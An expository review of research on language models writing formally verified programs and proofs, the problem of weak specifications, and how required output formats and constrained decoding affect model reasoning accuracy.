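The proof shows by induction that the last column never changes. When "cur" reaches zero, no digits remain, so "res" must be the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the full proof, roughly 150 lines, in about two minutes. The checker rejected the model's first two submissions and accepted the third.

Most recent work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. In Dafny and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, the author adds hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver completes the proof. In Lean, the proof is a separate mathematical object that Lean's kernel checks. Serbanuta and colleagues used Lean, and their checker rejects any submission that alters the theorem or relies on an assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. This prevents a model from succeeding by proving a different theorem or leaving part of the proof out.

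The guarantee depends on both the translation and the proof checker being correct. Serbanuta and colleagues prove statements about a Lean translation of the Rust program, so a translation error could invalidate the result. They ran both versions on 19,555 test cases and found no difference. Proof checkers can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, shows an invalid proof that Lean marked as checked because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed it.

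### How often models find a proof

In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that proofs were the bottleneck. These were the success rates on a single attempt for GPT-5.5, the best of ten models overall:

| Task | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.16% |
| Write the proof, given program and specification | 13.82% |
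| Do all three from the description | 6.76% |

GPT-5.5's proof success rate reached 48.5% on a sample of 200 problems when the model could use error messages to revise each proof up to ten times.

By October, newer models had nearly removed this bottleneck. Serbanuta and colleagues, whose company verifies code for customers, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the programs and specifications of 1,007 problems from the benchmark, which they split into 1,325 theorems. The model proved all of them in Lean, with a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof, and the checker accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official submission. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest. In Verus, with up to ten attempts per problem, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It may have seen some of the Verus proofs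 in training, since they had been public since May, but there were no existing Lean proofs of these theorems.

Progress in Dafny has been similar. DafnyBench removes the hints from verified programs and tests whether a model can restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single newer model, and that about 96% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models tested. Models used to do better in Dafny than in the alternatives. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reported in February that they struggled with Verus syntax and cited non-existent theorems in Lean. The October results suggest that the strongest models have largely overcome both problems.

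A perfect score on this benchmark doesn't mean models can prove every correct program. Xie and colleagues excluded problems that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures, because Verus didn't support them. They also discarded problems that an AI agent and human experts couldn't verify within about 40 minutes, so every remaining problem had a known proof. Serbanuta and colleagues still had to rewrite parts of 27 problems before their tools could translate them. They say they don't yet know how well the results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

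If the system finds no proof, it has to return a fallback, even when the program is correct. Giving the model a formal specification can also make the program worse. GPT-5.5's success rate at writing programs fell from 97.51% with only a description to 84.49% when a formal specification was added, and to 77.44% with the specification alone. Models often copied mathematical types that exist only in Verus specifications into the executable code, which caused errors even when the algorithm was right. These figures are for single attempts, and such errors should be easy to repair once the compiler reports them.

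### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what the user meant, because the user's request is in ordinary language. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returns 0 can be proved to meet it, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

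Vempaty and colleagues show that a high verification rate can be misleading. They reproduced another team's method, in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs in Dafny, and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal claim about their result, so Dafny had checked only basic properties such as whether they terminate. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. The remaining 3.4% contained claims written directly in the code, and these may or may not have been meaningful.

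Their own system requires every component to be linked to a defined specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Unless the tests or tools were at fault, these failures suggest that the specifications were too weak.

Human review doesn't catch every such case. After experts had reviewed the specifications in *VeriContest*, Xie and colleagues turned most of them into executable programs and tested them on wrong answers. This exposed 60 specifications that were too weak. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent, and its specification accepted the positions −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues call such a specification "incomplete", but in the terms used for checkers it is unsound, because it accepts bad programs.

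A specification can also describe the correct result but omit other requirements. *AxDafny* (2026) verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems, but only 6 of those programs passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The specifications didn't cover speed. Proofs don't inherently make programs slow. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes verified software that adds random noise to statistics to protect the privacy of the people whose data they summarize. Amazon's cloud service uses the software, which ran more than twice as fast as an existing library in one comparison.

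Success rates are lower when the specification must also match the request. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) counts a C program as a success only if the proof succeeds and a separate check finds that the specification matches the request. On three benchmarks, its method succeeded on 44.5%, 58.7% and 80.0% of tasks, compared with 5.5%, 6.5% and 44.3% for a single attempt by the same model. The highest rate came from the benchmark whose descriptions were closest to specifications, with named functions and data structures.

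Even a strong specification covers only part of a running system. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression library built in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original data exactly. In April 2026 a security test ran the library 105 million times on altered inputs and found no memory errors in the library's own code. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the test did find a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the runtime that Lean programs depend on. A second bug, in an unverified part of the library, allowed a specially prepared file to crash the library or make it unavailable.

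## Does a required format make models reason worse?

GPT-5.5 wrote worse programs when the prompt included a formal specification, and a model may also reason worse when the prompt only asks for JSON. In an example from *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo had to calculate what Eliza earns for a 45-hour week if she makes $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. In ordinary prose, the model worked through the steps and reached the right answer, $460. The model got the answer wrong when the prompt required a structured format.

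*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the tax as a model's performance in free text minus its performance in the required format. Developers who want structured output usually ask for the format in the prompt and also enforce it, typically with token masking. Only the enforcement provides a hard guarantee, so a loss caused by the request alone is not due to the guarantee. In practice, though, developers can hardly skip the request. Lee and colleagues did not test masking with prompts that omit the format, because this combination produces incoherent text.

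### The 2024 dispute

Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. They varied the wording of the prompts and had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extract the final answers. The table gives the percentage of correct GSM8K answers for four of the models. The prompt either only asked for JSON or also specified the fields.

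| Model | Free text | JSON | JSON with specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

These tests did not enforce the format. Claude 3 Haiku's sharp drop probably came mostly from malformed output, since 60% of its JSON answers on this task had parsing errors, which masking would have prevented. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no parsing errors and still lost 27 points.

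Tam and colleagues also tried JSON mode, a setting meant to ensure that a model returns valid JSON. On the last-letter task, it reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 56.7% to 1.8%. Every response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode, perhaps because the format kept it to the listed options.

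The paper concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but its only test of strict schema enforcement, with GPT-4o-mini, doesn't fit that conclusion well. The model scored higher on all three reasoning tasks when the schema was enforced than when it was only requested: 91.7% against 87.2% on GSM8K, 86.1% against 84.7% on last letters, and 81.8% against 81.5% on swapped objects. With free text, it scored higher still on GSM8K, at 94.6%, and slightly higher on swapped objects.

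Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, which makes the masking library Outlines and so has an obvious interest in the outcome. He objected mainly that the prompts were unequal. The free-text prompt spelled out the form of the answer, while a JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B said only "You must use the tool" and didn't describe a tool or the fields, or mention JSON. He also objected to using a language model to extract the answers, because the score depended on how they were extracted. On the same recorded last-letter responses, a strict text pattern found the right answer 35% of the time, Claude 57%, and a few looser patterns 61%.

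When Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, the structured version scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on swapped objects. The last-letter comparison used the same JSON prompt with and without enforcement, which is the right way to isolate its effect. But that test has only 150 questions, so the four-point gap is six answers. The enforced rule also required exactly four capital letters, which excludes some wrong answers as well as bad formatting.

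Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced these results on Llama 3 8B and then ran the same tasks on GPT-4o-mini. GSM8K and last letters again showed little difference. On swapped objects, free text scored 95.1% and enforced JSON 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, these scores fell to 92.7% and 65.9%. Enforcement doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because JSON without a strictly enforced schema did no better overall. The two unenforced versions scored 79.7% and 81.7% without examples, and 69.5% and 62.6% with them. Kurt was right about the flaws in the original study, but better prompts did not remove the loss in every case.

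### Request and enforcement measured separately

Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with one part for reasoning and one for the answer. The open models answered the same prompts with and without masking.

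That gives 144 comparisons with free text for the open models. Accuracy was significantly lower in 72 of them and significantly higher in 4. Mathematics had the most significant losses, 40 in 48 comparisons. The science questions had only 6, perhaps partly because a test of 198 questions can miss small effects. The table gives the average change in percentage points across the three tasks and the available formats.

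| Model | Free text, % correct | Change with request only | Change with request and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
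| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking, Lee and colleagues used the prompt that contained both the grammar and worked examples. In the open models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, 36 showed it without masking. Describing the format or adding examples in the prompt did not remove the loss.

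One possible reason is that models write less when they have to fill in a format. About 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the free-text response to the same question, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length had changed most. This suggests a link, but each question got only one randomly sampled response per condition, so some answers would have changed on a rerun even in the same format.

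As in 2024, the scoring method affected the results, and it accounted for about a third of the apparent loss in mathematics. The average loss was 10.1 points when a conventional program extracted the answers, but 6.6 when a language model judged whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, because the language model recognized correct answers in unfamiliar markup.

Three of the four closed models did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a format, and they mostly did better on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on these puzzles, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more carefully. Something similar happened with the open model Nemotron 3 Nano, which began its free-text answers to the puzzles with a table that it filled in too early, but reasoned first when answering in JSON.

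### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) reports a severe loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan used 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics collection. The unusually demanding JSON schema required the model to restate and classify the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every value with its unit and role, anticipate mistakes, check each step and describe another way to verify the result before giving the answer.

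A long prompt can make a model's answers worse whatever the required format, so Fan added a control in which the model received nearly the same instructions but answered in labelled sections of prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Brief instructions, free text | Detailed instructions, prose | Detailed instructions, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
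| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points when it answered in prose, and requiring JSON lowered it by another 28. Most of the drop came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Haiku reached the limit on 49% of the problems, and 45 of the 49 truncated responses were wrong. The answer field came last in the schema, so truncated responses usually ended before reaching it. Haiku scored 81.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 84.0% with a limit of 8,192.

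Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and asked for only two fields, reasoning and answer. In their mathematics test, Haiku scored 91.8% in free text, 1.1 points more when the prompt asked for JSON, and 3.0 points more with masking. Their problems were also easier on average, and Fan suggests that models can seem unaffected by the format tax when the tasks are too easy for them. For Haiku, however, Fan's own results suggest that the schema explains the difference better than the difficulty of the problems does. On the same hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with a schema of one reasoning field and one answer field, compared with 86.0% for free text in that batch. The combination of the long schema and the short token limit explains nearly all of the disagreement. A gap of 4.7 points remained at 8,192 tokens, but with only 100 problems it is hard to know how much of that gap is real.

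Token limits can distort any comparison between output formats. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-8B answers 93.2% of GSM8K problems correctly with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with a limit of 256, which cuts off 59% of its responses. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) directly compares the effects of token limit and format. On 360 logic tasks, accuracy was 77.2% with the original output requirements and 74.7% with explicit JSON. Raising the original limit from 2,048 to 3,072 tokens added 7.8 percentage points, about three times the difference between the formats.

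Truncation doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini. None of its responses reached the output limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. It still did 19 points worse in JSON than in prose with matching instructions. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks competes with the reasoning. The size of the schema also matters. With one reasoning field and one answer field, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, almost the same as the 59.0% it got in free text in that batch.

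Some interfaces leave a model no room to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 17% when the schema contained only an answer field. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 60% to 10% with forced function calling, in which the model must return the inputs to a software function. In practice, it returned the inputs without writing anything first. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it usually didn't, and it scored 57%. Fan attributes the drop to the interface rather than the format, which seems right, because the model had nowhere to write the reasoning it normally uses to reach an answer.

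Fan did not test token masking against a schema, so these losses are not evidence of how a hard guarantee affects quality. A developer who turns on structured output may well see them, though.

### Whether stronger models avoid the loss

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on the long-schema test in Fan's original batch, which is the best evidence that a strong model can fill in a long schema without reasoning any worse. When Fan later repeated the test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That is possible, but Sonnet's scores under the other conditions stayed stable, so any such change affected the long schema in particular.

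Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.092). On 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, which was also not significant (p = 0.169). Combining the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the results, and including a third, much harder test raises p to 0.17. When Opus could reason at length before answering, its JSON score on AIME was 94.7%.

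Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 cases. They asked for JSON, XML or YAML (another data format) on eight tasks, varied the persona that the prompt gave the model, and tested whether the format changed the number of right answers. They did not enforce the format in their main experiment. The 48 cases are 24 combinations of format and task, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. Three combinations showed an effect at one threshold or both, and in one of these YAML raised the last-letter score from 94.0% to 97.7%.

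A finding of no significant effect doesn't mean the effect is zero. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25% without JSON and 33% with it, and Yuan and colleagues count this as no effect because the test could not distinguish the difference from chance. Their results do rule out large and consistent losses on most of these tasks. The format affected OpenAI's reasoning model o3 less than GPT-4o, and it affected smaller models more. This fits the other two studies, where weaker models usually lost more.

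There is little evidence on the newest models. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* reports that a larger experiment with a model called Astra followed a different trend from the earlier one on the 360 logic tasks. Neither the losses in small open models nor the apparent lack of losses in some closed ones will necessarily carry over to the newest models.

### Writing quality and variety

Formats can also affect open-ended writing, where scores don't depend on a program extracting a single right answer. Lee and colleagues had five models complete writing tasks in free text and in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, and had another model grade the results. They did not use masking to enforce the format. Every model scored lower in LaTeX, by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100.

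The judge might have disliked the markup, so Lee and colleagues removed it and had the plain prose graded again. The scores hardly improved, which means the writing itself had become worse. Qwen3-32B, for instance, lost 6.8 points with the markup and 7.8 without it. Hidden reasoning before the answer didn't solve the problem. With it, GPT-5 nano wrote better overall, but its loss grew from 4.8 to 7.9 points.

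Asking for a format can also make answers more alike. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) uses questions with many equally good answers. One is "Name a tree", and 94% of the replies in ordinary text were "oak". When the prompt asked for a data format, the average surprisal of the answers, a measure of how uncommon they are, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, all towards the most common answer, and the model with the most unusual answers lost 1.31 bits. Similarly, asking for the word "amazing" in the prompt had reduced variety more than filtering for it did.

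The choice of format also matters. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) covers more than 280 experiments on information extraction, in which a model picks out facts from a text. Changing only the output format sometimes shifted the F1 score by over 40%. F1 combines the share of extracted facts that are correct with the share of the text's facts that the model found. No format was best for every model and dataset. A developer who must use structured output may gain more from testing a second format than from loosening the first.

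### What enforcement itself can cost

If a response counts as a success only when it is both right and in the required format, exact masking can't lower the success rate, provided no length limit cuts the response off, because it never lowers the probability of a valid output. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for the final answer in *Constrained Decoding*, holding the reasoning fixed and assuming that the right answer fits the required format.

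Measured accuracy can still fall if the scoring accepts broken formats. For example, a model might give the right answer in valid JSON 60% of the time, the right answer with a missing bracket 10% of the time, and a wrong answer in valid JSON 30% of the time. Lenient scoring counts 70% of these answers as correct. Masking moves the probability of the malformed answers to valid ones, some of which may be wrong, so the lenient score can end up anywhere from 60% to 70%. For a program that can't read malformed JSON, the score was 60% before masking and can only stay the same or rise.

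Lee and colleagues used lenient scoring, which counted right answers even in invalid outputs. In their open models, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If right answers were equally common among valid and invalid outputs, a program that reads only valid ones would get a right answer about 32% of the time without masking and 51% of the time with it. Developers who need the format would then gain much more from masking than they would lose from the small drop in accuracy that Lee and colleagues attribute to it.

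Nguyen and colleagues scored strictly and found, as expected, that masking matched or improved the accuracy of small and medium-sized open models when the prompt and format stayed the same. On the last-letter task, where Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely before answering in plain text, its accuracy was 60.7% without constraints and 66.1% with them. Much of the improvement came from rules that also restricted the content of the answer, for example to exactly four letters. Rules that enforced only the format helped less because the models mostly followed it already.

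The difference between reasoning inside JSON and reasoning freely often remained. With masking in both cases, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.0% on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 91.6% when it reasoned freely and then produced JSON. Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, with 78.4% compared to 73.5%, so the effect varies even within one model family.

Enforcing XML seriously harmed GPT-5.4 nano in the tests by Lee and colleagues. On mathematics, the model scored 88.9% in free text and 2.7 points less when the prompt asked for XML. With XML enforced, it scored 29.5% because it stopped doing the calculations and filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON caused no such problem, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with XML enforced, using the same prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had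 trained the newer model for structured output only in JSON.

With exact masking, a collapse this large is possible only if most of the model's correct answers broke the grammar before it was enforced. That may have happened, because the XML grammar banned "<" and ">" from the reasoning, although both are common in mathematics as inequality signs and ordinary XML permits ">" in text. If so, part of the loss came from a rule stricter than XML itself. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's system does more than mask tokens.

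Verma reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues, attributing the format tax to the decoder rather than the request. The book's claims apply only to the models and software it covers, so both conclusions may hold, each for different systems. Faulty enforcement software can do harm, as the naive JSON checker did with Mistral 7B.

Enforcement doesn't seem to be the main cause of the format tax, because models often do better when they answer in free text and convert the answer in a second call, which can enforce the format just as strictly. In the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, this two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly lowered it in 2. Hidden reasoning before a formatted answer raised accuracy in 43 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On the writing tasks, the second call reduced Qwen3-32B's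 loss from 6.8 points to 0.5, though some other models recovered only part of their loss.

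## Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

In tests by Lee and colleagues, models often did better when they answered in free text and formatted the answer in a second call. One likely reason is that a language model can do only a limited amount of computing per token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Every token therefore gets the same number of successive computing steps, however hard the question is. To take more steps, the model has to write more tokens, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose five dancers swap partners several times and the question is who Bob ends up with. A model that must answer immediately has to work out all the swaps within its layers, and there can be more swaps than layers. If it writes down the pairs after each swap, it has to work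 out only one swap at a time.

### What a transformer can compute without writing

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0 if its output grammar allows only finitely many outputs. TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve. Each gate in these circuits tests whether the number of "on" inputs reaches some threshold. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input, but the number of layers must stay the same. TC0 includes taking a majority vote, which a single gate can do for any number of votes, and, less obviously, multiplying two long numbers.

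Deciding whether one can drive from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets probably lies outside TC0. The obvious method follows the streets outwards one junction at a time, and the route can get longer as the map grows. The problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a program can solve with very little memory if it may guess each step. If TC0 and NL differ, as complexity theorists widely believe, no transformer restricted to answering "yes" or "no" can solve it for maps of every size.

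The proof builds on an earlier result that a threshold circuit of some fixed depth C can simulate a transformer producing one token. Masking adds only a multiplication by a fixed list of zeros and ones. If the longest permitted output has N tokens, stacking N such circuits gives a depth of N × C, which still doesn't grow with the input.

Letting the model write intermediate steps before its answer removes the limit. For any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps, some transformer can carry it out by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues therefore extend the grammar so that an output contains reasoning followed by an answer in the original format. They prove that masking with this extended grammar preserves the transformer's full computing power.

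The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and deterministic decoding. It doesn't cover grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a JSON schema with a free-text field of any length. Strictly speaking, it does cover every system with a fixed token limit, even one of 8,192, because the limit makes the set of outputs finite. The theorem is thus about inputs that grow without bound, and a developer can't use it to determine whether 50 tokens are enough for a particular question. It helps explain why GPT-4o did so much worse when Fan's schema contained only an answer field, but it doesn't explain the losses that Lee and colleagues found with schemas that had a reasoning field.

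### The order of the fields

A schema can contain a reasoning field and still leave no room for reasoning before the answer. One GSM8K problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, that she eats three and bakes with four, and that she sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns per day. Here are two possible outputs:

`{"answer": "18", "steps": ["16 - 3 - 4 = 9", "9 * 2 = 18"]}`

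`{"steps": ["16 - 3 - 4 = 9", "9 * 2 = 18"], "answer": "18"}`

In the first version, the model has to produce the answer when it has written only the opening brace and the field name. The schema dictates those characters, so they contain none of the calculation, and the model has to do it all at once. A large model may manage that here, but on a harder problem the steps, written after the answer, would come too late to help. In the second version, the model does one operation at a time and then copies the 18.

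The first schema allows infinitely many outputs because the steps can be any length. The proof still applies to its answer field if answers have a maximum length, since the model then always finishes the answer within a fixed number of tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo also put the answer first when its last-letter score collapsed in JSON mode. Software usually looks up JSON fields by name, so a developer can reverse their order without affecting the program that reads them.

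Putting the reasoning steps before the answer doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) used this order when they tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking is the main cause, whereas Lee and colleagues attributed the loss mostly to the request.

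The scoring may explain much of this disagreement. In that comparison, Reddy and colleagues counted right answers even when the JSON was malformed. When they counted only right answers in valid JSON, prompting alone and masking scored within 3.4 points of each other for every model. The largest model, for example, scored 47.0% with prompting and 47.6% with masking. The right answers lost through masking therefore seem to be mainly ones that a JSON-reading program couldn't have used. Backslashes may be one cause of the malformed JSON, because mathematical markup uses them in commands such as \sqrt and JSON requires them to be doubled.

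### Switching between free and constrained text

CRANE, the decoder that Banerjee and colleagues built on their theorem, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as "<<". CRANE then masks tokens that would break the grammar until the model writes the closing marker, after which it can write freely again. The prompt explains the markers and gives examples. The model can also use the markers for intermediate expressions, so the grammar constrains those too.

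The main test used GSM-Symbolic, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with variables and asks for a formula. These are the results for four of the nine models, in percent:

| Model | Answer only, no masking | Answer only, masking | Reasoning first, no masking | CRANE | Valid formulas with CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 | 94 |
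| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 | 92 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 | 88 |

When the nine models had to give only a formula, masking changed their accuracy by between −1 and +5 points. The low scores in these two columns therefore come from the missing reasoning, not from masking. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than free reasoning without masking, partly because it prevented syntax errors. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of valid formulas from 82% to 94%.

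CRANE also scored highest with all three models tested on FOLIO, where a model translates 203 reasoning problems into formal logic. The ordinary grammar already allowed reasoning in comments, and masking with that grammar scored higher than free reasoning with every model. CRANE scored another 3 to 7 points higher. The theorem can't explain this gain, because the model could already reason at any length in the comments.

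### Writing a draft and then converting it

Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which uses two calls. In the first, the model drafts an answer without constraints. In the second, the same model or a different one receives the question and the draft, and writes the final output under masking.

In their explanation, A is the total probability of the tokens that the checker allows at a given step, and masking the other tokens moves the model's next-token distribution by −ln A nats. If a model is about to write "Let's", an opening brace might have a probability of 0.01, and forcing it adds 4.6 nats. If the prompt already contains a finished draft and the model only has to convert it, the brace might have a probability of 0.9, and forcing it adds 0.1 nats.

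A low A may reflect a change that the rule makes unavoidable. If the rule requires every output to start with a brace, every output from the conditioned distribution must start with one too. The draft helps by changing the prompt, which makes the model more likely to write valid JSON without the constraint, so the rule requires a smaller change. But a small change doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. When the program chose among five drafts by how little masking changed the final output, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 47.0%, compared with 50.0% for a majority vote.

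The table shows accuracy on MATH500. The last column gives the share of correct drafts that led to a correct final answer.

| Model | Free draft | Masking in one call | Draft, then masking | Correct drafts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 75.7% |

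Drafting improved on ordinary masking for every model, but some of the gain came from writing more text. When both methods were limited to 600 tokens in total, the gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23.2 points to 3.4. For the 1-billion-parameter model, a 900-token limit reduced the gain from 13.8 points to 9.4.

### Waiting for a trigger token

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines reasoning and formatting in a single call. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace. After that, the program masks tokens until the JSON object is complete, then stops.

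They compared the trigger method with results from Tam and colleagues, who had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from free text. Llama 3 8B scored higher with the trigger method than with extraction on GSM8K (77.9% against 74.7%) and swapped objects (39% against 27%), but slightly lower on last letters (69.1% against 70.1%).

The largest gain, 27 points for another model, was on medical diagnosis, and it probably had more to do with the extraction than with reasoning. Claude sometimes put the diagnosis in a sentence that the scoring program couldn't read. Llama 3 8B had a reported score of 12% with extraction, although the correct diagnosis appeared in 49.1% of the extracted texts.

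The method fails when the trigger comes too early. Small models sometimes write a brace in the middle of a calculation, and masking then forces them to answer before they have finished it. On GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0% with the trigger method and 73.8% when a larger model extracted the answer from its free text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only the end token as a trigger, so that masking starts when the model has finished writing. This approach wastes tokens if the model answers first and explains afterwards.

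### What the guarantee covers

With all of these decoders, the guarantee applies only to the constrained part. The draft may contain anything, including broken JSON. The draft and the JSON object together aren't valid JSON, so the program has to separate them before returning the result.

The constrained part can fail to appear. CRANE produced valid formulas 88% to 100% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, depending on the model, but only 76% to 88% of the time on FOLIO. In a test on four models, draft-conditioned decoding's final outputs followed the schema 96.8% to 100% of the time. The failures probably come mostly from texts that reached the length limit or, in CRANE's case, from models that never wrote an opening marker. Small models may also repeat themselves endlessly in the free part. Nguyen and colleagues propose a token limit for that part, after which masking starts even if the model hasn't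 finished. For a hard guarantee, the program must also reserve enough tokens to complete a valid answer.

The final part may also misreport the draft. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model's reasoning ended with "The final answer is $52,500", but the answer field contained "52". The schema probably allowed only digits, so the checker blocked the comma after "52" and the model closed the field. In another example, the reasoning ended with 0 and the field contained 30. Both fields were valid, so a program that read only the field would not have detected the error. In the table above, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer, while at most 3.3% of wrong drafts led to a correct one.

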